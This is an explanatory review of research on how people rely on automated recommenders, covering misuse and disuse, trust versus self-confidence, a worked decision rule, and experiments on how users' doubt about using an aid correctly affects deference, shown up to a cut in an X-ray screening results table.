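# Reliance and attention when people use an unfamiliar automated recommender

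## What an automated recommender does and what a new user does not know

An automated recommender is a computer aid that proposes a decision or action, which its user can accept or reject. The most familiar ones suggest films and purchases. Others advise people in defence, aviation, healthcare and industrial plants, where a wrong choice can be fatal. Such aids usually improve decisions, but they make mistakes, so the user has to judge when to follow the advice and how much to check first. This is harder for a new user who is unsure whether they are using the aid as its designers intended.

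In a laboratory task from the University of Western Australia, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*) asked 131 undergraduates to send uncrewed vehicles on search missions. For each mission, a map showed two vehicles. The better one depended on three scores, where lower was better: time to reach the search area, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and fuel use. Each score had a percentage weight, and conditions such as rain along a vehicle's path raised or lowered a score. An aid called the Recommender used the same information to recommend one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. Participants had 25 seconds to pick a plan, and then learned whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had.

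The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had either missed a relevant condition or miscalculated the effect of one. Suppose time carries 80% of the weight, the aerial vehicle scores 12 and the ground vehicle 10, and rain on the ground vehicle's path adds 5 to its score. The aerial vehicle is then the better choice because its score is lower, 12 against 15. If the Recommender misses the rain, it proposes the ground vehicle.

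This format is common. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes six studies in which people respond to an aid's proposals. Several of these studies involve choosing or directing uncrewed vehicles.

### The stages of automation and supervisory control

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. In the vehicle task, a sensor gathers information when it reports rain, and a program analyses that information when it adds the rain's effect to the travel time. The Recommender reaches the third stage, selecting a decision, when it proposes Plan A. It does not act, because only the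 participant can commit a vehicle.

Aids at the decision stage also differ in how much choice they leave to the user. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) tested NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which ranks runways for an aircraft in distress by the expected loss of life. A pilot gets a list to look through, whereas the students got a single proposal and one alternative.

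People use a system's analysis differently when the system also recommends a choice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students do the vehicle task in two blocks, one with recommendations and one without. Some groups also saw graphs of the system's calculations, which were sometimes wrong. With recommendations, participants chose better and faster but were worse at telling whether the calculations on the screen were accurate. The researchers suspect that people look harder at an analysis when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. The experiment varied the advice and the amount of information, but not the participants' experience.

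Jamieson and Skraaning argue that stage models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so the stages are safest used to distinguish the aid's work from the person's.

The vehicle task reflects a change in the operator's job from direct control to supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong, while machines do the moment-to-moment steering. *GURU* (2026), a description of a multi-agent system for engineering and operations, explains that one person cannot steer a large team of aircraft directly because the situation changes before they can choose routes, avoid collisions and restore radio links for every aircraft. US civil rules for small drones take this workload into account and forbid one person to fly more than one at a time without a waiver. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has demonstrated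 supervisory control with one mission commander overseeing several cooperating aircraft.

A recommender can help an operator supervise a team of drones. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested software that suggests the operator's next action. Operators followed its suggestions in most instances and believed, on average, that they could manage 7.5 drones with it and 6.8 without it. But a high acceptance rate does not by itself show good judgement, since people can accept bad advice as readily as good advice.

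### Four outcomes and the words for them

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes. Two of them are errors, called misuse (accepting a wrong recommendation) and disuse (rejecting a correct one).

The table converts Tatasciore and colleagues' published rates into counts per 100 missions, with the Recommender's advice right in 75 and wrong in 25. It covers the 64 participants who saw no rating of the Recommender's confidence. They used two displays. The plainer one showed how the Recommender weighted the three scores, and the fuller one also showed how it had calculated them.

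| Outcome per 100 missions | Plainer display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 64 | 68 |
| Rejected right advice (disuse) | 11 | 7 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 18 | 18 |
| Accepted wrong advice (misuse) | 7 | 7 |

With the plainer display, disuse was the commoner error by count. But right advice was also three times as common as wrong advice. Participants erred on 15% of the right recommendations and on 28% of the wrong ones, so a wrong recommendation was nearly twice as likely to lead to an error. (A mission on which time ran out also counted as an error, so both figures may include a few cases of no decision at all.)

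The terms misuse and disuse predate this way of counting. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about automation in general, used misuse to mean overreliance and disuse to mean neglect of automation that would have helped. They also used abuse to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. Researchers studying AI advice now often use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines these as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice, which are the same two errors.

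Reliance means acting on a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. Researchers who study alarms use the word more narrowly. They say a person complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by carrying on when it is silent. This distinction does not apply directly to the Recommender, which is never silent because it proposes a plan on every mission.

Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude rather than a behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that ranges from autopilots to industrial controllers, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but workload, self-confidence (the user's belief that they could decide correctly unaided) and lack of time also affect whether they rely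 on it. For example, the procedure required NASA's pilots to end up with the aid's top choice, so their reliance on it did not measure their trust.

Trust should also be calibrated, meaning that the user's estimate of the aid's reliability should match its actual reliability. A participant who thinks the Recommender is right nine times in ten overestimates its reliability, and one who thinks it is no better than a coin toss underestimates it.

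Two further terms describe how people come to accept bad advice. Complacency means monitoring or checking automation less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of it as using the aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on automation and decision aids, found that experts as well as beginners show both tendencies, and traced both largely to attention. It linked automation bias to errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice.

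Neither term means the same thing as misuse. A participant who keeps approving Plan A without reading it, mission after mission, is complacent even while the advice is right and no error shows up. A participant who checks every score carefully but adds them up wrong and accepts a bad plan has misused the recommender without being complacent.

### Four things a new user may not know

A recommender can be unfamiliar because the user does not know how often it is right, what information it uses, how to operate and read it, or how good their own judgement is by comparison. In the vehicle task, a user can lack any one of these kinds of knowledge while having the other three.

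A new user may read the screen fluently, know which conditions the Recommender takes into account and have a fair idea of their own skill, but have only a phrase to go on for its error rate. Participants in the 2024 experiment began with little more than that, because the training described the Recommender as "only reasonably reliable" and gave no overall figure. In the 2025 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues described an aid that was right 80% of the time as "a highly reliable system", though not a perfect one. The two aids differed by five percentage points, but a user going by the wording would probably guess a much wider gap. Users can't tell the error rate from the look of the screen either. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used the same kind of task with 193 participants and gave some of them a more reliable Recommender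 than others.

A user who has kept a tally and knows that three in four proposals are right, but does not know which conditions the Recommender considers, knows how often to expect a mistake but not which missions are likely to bring one. The plainer display does not help them predict this, since it does not show whether the rain went into the calculation. The screen also showed a written mission statement that had no bearing on the choice of vehicle, and a user who knew the exact error rate could still wrongly assume that the Recommender took the statement into account.

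Knowing how to operate and read the aid is separate from knowing its record and inputs. On the fuller display, shorter bars meant better scores, so a participant who assumed that taller bars were better would read the graph backwards. On a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the researchers put an error into the Recommender's calculations that was too small to change which vehicle was better. A user who treats any error in the graph as proof of a bad plan will reject good advice on those missions.

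Finally, a new user may not know how good they are at the task. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the 64 participants in the table chose the better vehicle 84% of the time on average. Accepting every proposal would have scored 75%, so the average participant did better than the Recommender, but a participant one standard deviation below average scored about 71% and did worse. With the Recommender's help and the plainer display, the group scored about 82%, which is no improvement on practice, though the comparison is rough because the practice was short and came first. Participants who don't know whether their own accuracy is above or below 75% have trouble deciding whose answer to prefer when theirs differs from the Recommender's, even if they know everything about the Recommender. Tatasciore and colleagues caution that users cannot always estimate accurately how hard a task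 is or how well they are doing.

### Doubt about correct use

Doubt about correct use is a user's uncertainty about whether they have operated, read or applied the recommender as intended. It often comes from not knowing how to operate and read the recommender, but a user can have either the doubt or the ignorance without the other. One participant may read the bars backwards and never question it, while another reads them correctly but keeps wondering whether short really means good.

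The recommender's stated uncertainty is about the plan it proposes, not about whether the user is using the aid correctly. In the 2024 experiment, 67 participants saw a label with each proposal, which gave the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had taught them that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. On "somewhat confident" missions, participants accepted right advice less often (87% against 91%) and rejected wrong advice more often (74% against 64%). But a user can understand the label and be sure of using the aid properly even when the recommender is only somewhat confident, or see "highly confident" and still wonder whether they have misread the graph beside it. Tatasciore and colleagues varied the display and the presence of the label, and trained everyone to use the Recommender, but they did not vary or measure doubt about correct use.

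Inexperience in the task is also separate from unfamiliarity with the aid, as the NASA study shows. Its 35 participants were professional airline pilots who knew a good deal about choosing a runway but were new to the Emergency Landing Planner. Afterwards, some wrote "Unsure of algorithm" and "Not familiar with criteria", and another found the aid useful once they remembered it was there. On 27% of trials, the pilots did not report understanding why the top choice was ranked first. Dao and colleagues add that when pilots did understand, this may have been because of their flying experience rather than the aid's explanations. The procedure fixed the final choice, so these comments are evidence of what experts did not know about the aid, but not of whether they would have followed it if they had been free to choose.

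The students in Western Australia were new to both the vehicle task and the Recommender. They are the more typical participants, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A novice in such an experiment may follow bad advice because the task is too hard for them to spot the error or because they do not know how to read the aid, and the acceptance rate does not show which.

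## How a user decides whether to follow a recommendation

A person using a recommender for the first time has not yet seen it succeed or fail. Their first decisions depend on what they already believe about machines, what others have told them about this one, and how well they think they could do the task alone. Researchers have mostly studied these beliefs using industrial controllers, alarms and decision aids, varying the machine's faults or what people heard about it. They rarely, if ever, varied people's doubt about whether they were using the machine correctly.

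### Trust before first use

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues, who studied trust in automated vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and task difficulty. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the automation, including how it behaves and how reliable it is.

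In the vehicle task, a student who has always been wary of computers has low dispositional trust. The 25-second limit affects the student's situational trust, and seeing the Recommender miss the rain changes their learned trust. People also develop some learned trust before first use, from instructions, other users and similar products.

A person's general tendency to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as they get to know what they are dealing with, so it should affect new users more than experienced ones. Psychologists can measure this tendency, though not very precisely. Lee and See cite a questionnaire on trust in other people whose scores correlated at 0.56 when the same people took it again seven months later.

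Trusting people aren't necessarily gullible. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people monitored automation for failures while its reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation spotted 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers spotted 18.7%. One possible explanation is that trusting people adjust their trust better to what the automation can do, though Lee and See say this needs further study.

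A user's initial trust depends on instructions as well as disposition. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A new user usually has little information about performance but may have a clear statement of purpose. In a 1996 experiment with a simulated plant, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust based on it. But users cannot learn from a statement of purpose how often a recommender is wrong.

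Doubt about correct use also relates directly to purpose, which Lee and See define as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended. A user may be sure that the designers did good work but unsure whether they had this kind of case in mind. Such a user has less reason to rely on the designers' good intentions.

A machine's reputation can offset its actual record. People tend to respond more slowly to a warning system after it has given false alarms. In a 1995 study that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this slowing.

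### The expectation that automation is nearly perfect

Some people expect a machine to be accurate simply because it is a machine, a rule of thumb researchers call the machine heuristic. Oh and Park (2022), in *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, tested it on 89 adults in South Korea by telling one group that an artificial intelligence had picked a list of videos for them and the other that a human editor had. Both groups got the same 14 videos, half of which contained inappropriate material such as hate speech or fake news. On a seven-point scale of attitudes, the supposed AI averaged 4.18 and the supposed human 3.62.

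This difference was only just statistically significant, and it concerns how much people liked the recommender, not whether they relied on it. Among the participants who trusted machines most, those who were more convinced that a machine had chosen the videos liked the recommender less. Oh and Park suggest that these participants expected the machine to know their tastes and were disappointed by a list the researchers had fixed in advance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure disappointment, and answers to the three questions about trust in machines were not very consistent with one another.

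Lee and See report that people who expect an automated aid to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it makes mistakes. Suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time and its user would be right 80% of the time alone. The user would do better with the recommender, but if they expected 100%, the first error may look like a sign that it is broken. So very high initial trust can lead to disuse as well as misuse.

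### How trust and reliance affect each other

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a feedback loop. Information about the automation shapes the user's beliefs, and these beliefs shape trust. Trust, self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of using the automation together determine whether the user intends to rely on it. Lack of time or a mistake in setting up the automation can still prevent the user from carrying out that intention. A user who relies on the automation sees how it performs, which changes their beliefs about it.

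The feedback loop between trust and use can, over time, turn a small difference in trust between two operators into a large difference in behavior, even when they use the same machine. The slightly more trusting operator switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more. The other keeps control, learns little about the automation and has no reason to become more trusting.

How far they diverge depends on whether people can judge the automation without relying on it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, treat this as a basic difference between types of automation. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is performing while ignoring its information, whereas an office worker can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it.

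A recommender usually shows its proposal whether or not the user accepts it, but to judge the recommender, the user also needs to find out whether the proposal was right. Participants in the vehicle task found this out after every mission, so someone who rejected the Recommender's plan could still see that it would have worked. A doctor who rejects a recommended treatment and chooses another may never find out what the first would have done, so an unfavourable first impression of the recommender could last much longer.

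### Trust weighed against self-confidence

A user may trust a recommender and still reject its advice because they trust their own judgement more. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in the early 1990s using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the plant's automatic controllers on or take over by hand, and the researchers introduced faults. They compared how much the operators used the automation with the operators' ratings of their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

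*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that operators' choices corresponded to their trust and self-confidence together. A statistical model that combined these with each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults produced the same pattern, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended towards automation.

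The percentages are for the whole model, so they overstate what trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. Gao and Lee note that whether operators used automatic control also depended on whether they had been using it before.

Gao and Lee turned this account into a computer model in which a person's preference for automation is their trust minus their self-confidence:

P = T − SC

A positive P means the person prefers automation and a negative P means they prefer manual control, but they switch only when P passes a threshold, which was 0.27 in the version Gao and Lee fitted to their data. Suppose an operator's trust is 0.6 and their self-confidence is 0.7, so P is −0.1. They will stay with whichever mode they are already using, because P is neither below −0.27, which would move them to manual control, nor above 0.27, which would move them to automation. Two operators with the same trust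 and self-confidence can therefore make opposite choices if they started in different modes.

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who had run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in their reliance across four conditions. Without the threshold, it accounted for 6% in one of those conditions, because the simulated operators kept switching between types of control while the real ones tended to stick with one for a whole trial. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so their result shows that the model can describe these operators but not that it would predict what other people do.

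Using a recommender also differs from running a plant, because the user decides on each new proposal separately, whereas the plant operators could choose a type of control and leave it in place. Habit may therefore matter less with a recommender, although a user who routinely approves everything behaves much like an operator who leaves the automation on.

Self-confidence also seems to affect reliance outside the plant. Lee and See describe a 1997 study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The drivers were more confident of finding their own way in the familiar city.

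### A simple decision rule

Neither model has a separate term for users' doubt about whether they are using the recommender correctly, so the following rule adds one. The rule is an original illustration, not a published model or a finding about how people think.

Suppose the user has to choose between two options and wants to be right as often as possible. Let *s* be their estimate of their own accuracy without the recommender. Let *q* be the chance, as they see it, that they are using the recommender correctly, *p* its accuracy if they are, and *r* its accuracy if they are not. The recommender's effective accuracy, from the user's point of view, is then

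*qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*

The user follows the recommender if this is higher than *s*, and otherwise goes with their own answer.

Suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time when used correctly and 50% of the time when used incorrectly, and a user thinks there is a 60% chance they are using it correctly. Its effective accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the user expects to be right 80% of the time alone, they should reject advice that conflicts with their own answer, even though the recommender is more accurate than they are when used correctly. Following the advice would make sense only if they put the chance of correct use above 75%.

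If the user's errors are unrelated to the recommender's, the user will be right in about 58% of their disagreements and the recommender in about 42%, so the choice between them is fairly close.

A user who can't make sense of the screen may also start to doubt whether they understand the problem at all. If this lowers *s*, their confidence in their own answer, from 0.80 to 0.65, they should follow the recommender, because their confidence in its advice is now higher, at 0.74. So doubt about whether they are using the recommender correctly can increase or decrease reliance, depending on whether it lowers the user's confidence more in the advice or in themselves.

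Either decision can be a mistake, because the rule depends on what the user believes, which may be wrong. If the confident user is actually using the recommender correctly, rejecting its advice gives them 80 right answers in 100 instead of 90. If the shaken user is still 80% accurate and is using the recommender incorrectly, following its advice gives them 50 right answers in 100 instead of 80.

The decision also depends heavily on *r*, the accuracy that results when the user applies the advice incorrectly. An *r* of 0.5 means that incorrect use makes the advice no better than a coin toss. But a user who misreads which of two options the recommender favours will choose the other one, which turns 90% accuracy into 10%. With *r* at 0.1, the effective accuracy is only 0.58, and even the user with *s* at 0.65 should reject the advice.

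The rule treats all errors as equally serious, but in practice people also consider what they stand to lose. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, models the intention to trust as the result of weighing a trusting attitude against perceived risk. The rule can include this by multiplying each chance of error by how serious the error would be. The shaken user has a 26% chance of error with the recommender and a 35% chance without it. If an error made on the recommender's advice is twice as serious for the user, perhaps because a manager would be less forgiving of it, the weighted risks are 0.52 and 0.35, and the user does better to reject the advice.

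### Where people depart from the rule

The average participant in the 2024 vehicle experiment came close to following the rule. Participants without confidence labels had outscored the Recommender during practice, so they should have chosen their own answer whenever the two differed. If they had ignored the Recommender and kept up their practice accuracy of 84%, they would have agreed with it on about 63 of the 75 missions where it was right and 4 of the 25 where it was wrong. With the plainer display, they agreed with it on 64 and 7. The comparison is rough, and an average can hide some people who followed almost every recommendation and others who followed very few.

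*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* gives three reasons why people use automation too much or too little: they may not realise they have a choice, they may misjudge how good the options are, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. An example of the first is a NASA pilot who forgot that a landing planner was available, then found it useful after remembering it.

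Misjudgement seems to be common. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In the rule's terms, *s* was too high compared with the automation's accuracy, which leads to disuse.

Algorithm aversion is a general distrust of advice from algorithms and a preference for advice from people. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, summarise earlier work in which people preferred human forecasts to an algorithm's even when the humans had also made errors. A user with this attitude puts *p* too low because the advice comes from a machine. People's stated preferences are not a reliable guide to whether they have this attitude. Lee and See cite research in which people reported preferring automated aids but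 were more likely to disuse them than human ones.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment shows that people can be swayed by bad advice even from a source they trust less. They asked 694 professionals in France to compare two fictitious résumés for a human resources job, one of them clearly more suitable. Some participants got no recommendation, while others got a right or wrong one from either a human expert or an algorithm. Participants trusted the human's recommendations more than the algorithm's, but when the algorithm recommended the less suitable candidate, they still favoured that candidate.

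The recruiters may have preferred the human expert partly for reasons other than algorithm aversion. They learned that the expert headed a recruitment agency the company had used several times, while the algorithm came from a start-up. A sensible person might give more weight to the adviser with the longer history, human or not. The experiment varied the source and quality of the advice but did not test whether the recruiters felt unsure how to use it.

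In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often rejected good advice from both. Among those who did rely on advice, those who liked the aid more than the person shifted their reliance towards the aid in the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trusting the aid more than the person significantly predicted reliance. The decision rule does not include liking, because liking an adviser is not evidence that it is more accurate.

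Even a user's stated trust poorly predicts what they will do next. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed studies in which people reported high trust but still chose manual control, and others in which people with low trust used poor automation anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. Following advice may take less effort than rejecting it. In the experiment described in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, people took longer to reject an AI's advice than to follow it, especially when the AI was highly reliable. A busy user might accept some loss of accuracy to save that time, which would be an error under the rule because the rule ignores effort.

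The rule also does not cover the decision to ask for advice. *Is it auto or manual?* describes two experiments in which people judged the motion of dots on a screen with help from an algorithm. Participants were right about 95% of the time on easy trials and 55% on hard ones. In the first experiment, they could choose whether to see a recommendation, and the algorithm was right either 70% or 80% of the time. Under the rule, both algorithms were worth following on hard trials and neither was on easy ones. But on easy trials, participants asked for advice more often when the algorithm was right 80% of the time than when it was right 70% of the time, even though they were more accurate than either algorithm.

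Users may sometimes benefit from consulting a recommender that is less accurate than they are. Someone who is right 95% of the time on average can still look away or see very little on a particular trial. Advice that is right 80% of the time is worth having on that trial, and the user can ask for it without having to follow it.

In the second experiment, the recommendation appeared by itself after either 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, participants more often looked at the advice and then disagreed with it. Their response times suggested at least two kinds of user. Some quickly agreed with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, treating its advice as a better-than-chance guess. Others took longer and tried to combine the recommendation with what they had seen of the dots.

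## How doubt about using the recommender correctly affects reliance

A user who is unsure whether they are using a recommender correctly may follow it (deference), work around it (avoidance) or ask for help (confirmation-seeking). Suppose a participant in the vehicle task can't remember whether short bars mean good scores or bad ones. They might accept Plan A because they think the Recommender's choice is probably better than one they would make without understanding its graph. They might ignore the proposal and compare the vehicles themselves. Or they might ask an instructor, or the software if it can answer questions, whether they have read the graph correctly.

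The simple decision rule can account for either deference or avoidance, but it does not cover asking for confirmation, which postpones the decision.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow a machine without looking at contrary evidence from people who see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Only the second group is deferring to the machine, but an acceptance rate does not distinguish between the two.

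To find out what doubt does, researchers would need two groups with the same aid and the same skill, one of them unsure whether they were using the aid properly. They would then have to record how often each group accepted right and wrong advice, and how often each asked for help. None of the following studies did all of this, so their evidence is indirect. They run from the closest to the most distant:

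1. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don’t Know*, made some people feel inexpert and changed the format of an AI's advice after they had practised with it.
2. An, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Living Dashboards*, watched new users of a data display, at least one of whom asked an AI whether they had used a function properly.
3. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people's confidence in their own answers with their use of an AI's answers.
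4. Schaffer, O’Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, asked people how well they knew a type of game before they played it with an AI adviser.
5. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared students with professional screeners.

Closeness is not the same as strength. The dashboard study concerns exactly the right kind of doubt but involved very few people.

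### When the advice changes format

Hood recruited 103 people online for a first experiment and 157 for a second, and asked them to play film executives. They looked at a fake film poster and, with advice from an AI agent called Artemis, decided whether to begin or cancel production. They gained five cents when their choice matched that of most people in an earlier test, and lost five cents when it didn't.

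Before this, everyone read tips about posters and took a test, but only half got tips that helped with the test. In the first experiment, people with the helpful tips later rated their own expertise at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the others. The tips were assigned at random, so the groups differed in how expert they felt but probably not in how good they were at judging posters.

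Artemis gave its advice either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). For about half the participants, the format switched between the practice and the real decisions. In the first experiment, people who felt inexpert accepted 4.9 recommendations on average after a switch and 3.8 without one. People who felt expert accepted 3.9 after a switch and 3.7 without one. The unexpected format seems to have made people who felt inexpert defer more to Artemis.

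That result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Artemis recommended beginning production every time, so people who felt unsure may simply have been saying yes. Second, the statistical support is unclear. Hood gives a p-value of 0.068 for the difference in how the two groups responded to the switch, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test statistic printed beside it would normally give about 0.046. One of these numbers is probably an error.

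The second experiment included both recommendations to begin and recommendations to cancel, and the same pattern appeared in a weaker form (p = 0.046). People who felt inexpert accepted 4.5 recommendations after a switch and 3.9 without one, while people who felt expert accepted 4.2 after a switch and 4.4 without one. Those who felt inexpert and saw a switch were therefore not unusually dependent on Artemis. The group that felt inexpert and saw no switch stood out because it accepted the fewest recommendations, so feeling inexpert did not by itself make people defer.

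Hood suggests that people who felt they did not understand the task well enough deferred to the machine. The questionnaire after the second experiment only partially supports this. Ratings of self-confidence, which included agreement with "I knew what I was doing", did not explain the pattern, but ratings of reliance did. Hood concludes that participants consciously chose to rely on Artemis. However, one of the three reliance questions asked whether they had accepted the recommendation, so the ratings would be expected to match how often they accepted it.

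It is also unclear whether the switch made anyone doubt that they were reading Artemis correctly, because Hood did not ask participants how they perceived it. Most people can understand both "likely" and "75-percent probability", and the change may only have drawn their attention to the advice. The experiments also did not measure decision quality, so the extra acceptances could have been good or bad.

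### Asking the machine for confirmation

Unlike Hood's participants, who had two buttons and no way to ask a question, those in An and colleagues' study could type questions to an AI. Six of the twelve used a dashboard of sales data whose charts shrank when unused. The AI pointed them to useful charts and proposed new ones, which they could accept or reject. After a demonstration and a few minutes' practice, they worked through ten questions about the data while thinking aloud.

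One participant (L2) correctly used drill-down, which opens a summary figure to show the more detailed figures behind it, and then asked the AI to validate the approach. Another (L6) asked the AI to double-check answers. While getting used to the dashboard, participants also asked what an axis showed or what units a column used.

L2's question shows that someone can use a system correctly and still want reassurance. L2 did the work before asking, so neither deference nor avoidance describes this behaviour well. A record of accepted and rejected advice would not capture it.

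But the study was small and exploratory. An and colleagues did not formally code what participants said, so they have no count of how often people asked for confirmation after getting something right. The set-up may also have encouraged these requests, since the AI was available throughout and the researchers had told participants to reason through the tasks themselves.

Users who ask the AI itself for confirmation and take its word are deferring to it, and the confirmation is only as reliable as the AI. The researchers deliberately gave the AI the structure of the data and the charts on the screen but not the underlying values, so it could reasonably judge whether drilling down was a sensible method but had little basis for confirming a figure. It also made mistakes, such as suggesting steps in the wrong order. Some participants, especially self-described experts, checked its answers against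 existing charts, while others kept relying on it despite repeated failures.

### Low confidence and low familiarity

Deference is linked much more clearly to people's doubt about their own answers than to doubt about whether they are using the recommender correctly. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered a problem, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest.

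Each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 0.58. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.8% chance of adoption means odds of about 4.5. Four steps reduce those odds to about 0.5, or a one-in-three chance, which is close to the observed figure. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact and did not control how confident people felt, so harder problems may have made people both less confident and more likely to need the AI.

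Someone who finds a problem hard but knows how to use the AI has good reason to take its answer. That reason is much weaker for someone who suspects they entered the problem incorrectly, because their mistake could have made the advice wrong. The confidence ratings do not show which of these situations a person is in.

Schaffer and colleagues used a broader measure, asking 529 online participants how familiar they were with a type of game. In the game, three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill. Each orders either a hot dog or a lobster. Lobster is better for the person ordering it in any one round, but everyone does better if they all order hot dogs. Participants played with two simulated diners and could move the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to get a recommendation.

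People who claimed more familiarity with such games reported more trust in the Guru but followed its advice less. A rise of one standard deviation in claimed familiarity went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in trust and a fall of 0.29 in following advice. People who said they were new to the game therefore tended to follow the Guru more, as deference would predict. This was usually sensible, because participants made the best choice in 59% of rounds, while a Guru without errors would have made it in 78% and the most error-prone version in 60%.

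Even so, participants followed the Guru in only about a third of rounds. They had to ask for its advice before they could follow it, so a low rate could mean that they ignored the advice or never asked for it. Adding an explanation raised the rate from about 30% to about 40% among the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity, and had no clear effect on the rest. Some of the least familiar participants may have avoided advice they didn't understand, though the experiment did not test this directly.

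One version of the Guru came closer to testing doubt about correct use, because participants could set it up badly. Before it would recommend anything, they had to set two sliders to estimate how often the other diners would copy their orders, and bad settings led to bad advice. People followed this version less when the researchers built errors into it, but errors made little difference to whether people followed an automatic version without sliders. Schaffer and colleagues point out that the sliders may simply have made the errors easier to notice. They did not measure how sure participants were of their settings, so their results do not show whether participants blamed the Guru or themselves.

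### Novices and experts

In a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, experts seemed to follow an automated aid's advice more than novices did. The researchers had expected the opposite, which is what should happen if feeling unsure leads to deference. They asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of cabin baggage, and excluded one student's results for poor performance. Half of each group had an aid that could put a red frame around a suspicious bag or the suspicious object in it. Users could choose between these cues or turn them off. The aid was right on 75% of images. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or pointed to the wrong object.

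The researchers measured detection with a statistic called *d′*, which compares how often people report a weapon that is there with how often they report one that isn't:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here, *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. The aid raised the students' average *d′* from 1.15 to 1.49 but barely changed the screeners' (2.29 without it, 2.33 with it). The difference between these two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). The aid also helped students mark the weapon's position correctly more than it helped screeners, and this difference was significant.

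These scores are easier to understand as percentages. The figures below are approximate, because they come from converting each group's average scores.

| Group | Weapons reported | Harmless bags wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Students without the aid | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 67% | 15% |
| Screeners without the aid | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 84% | 9% |

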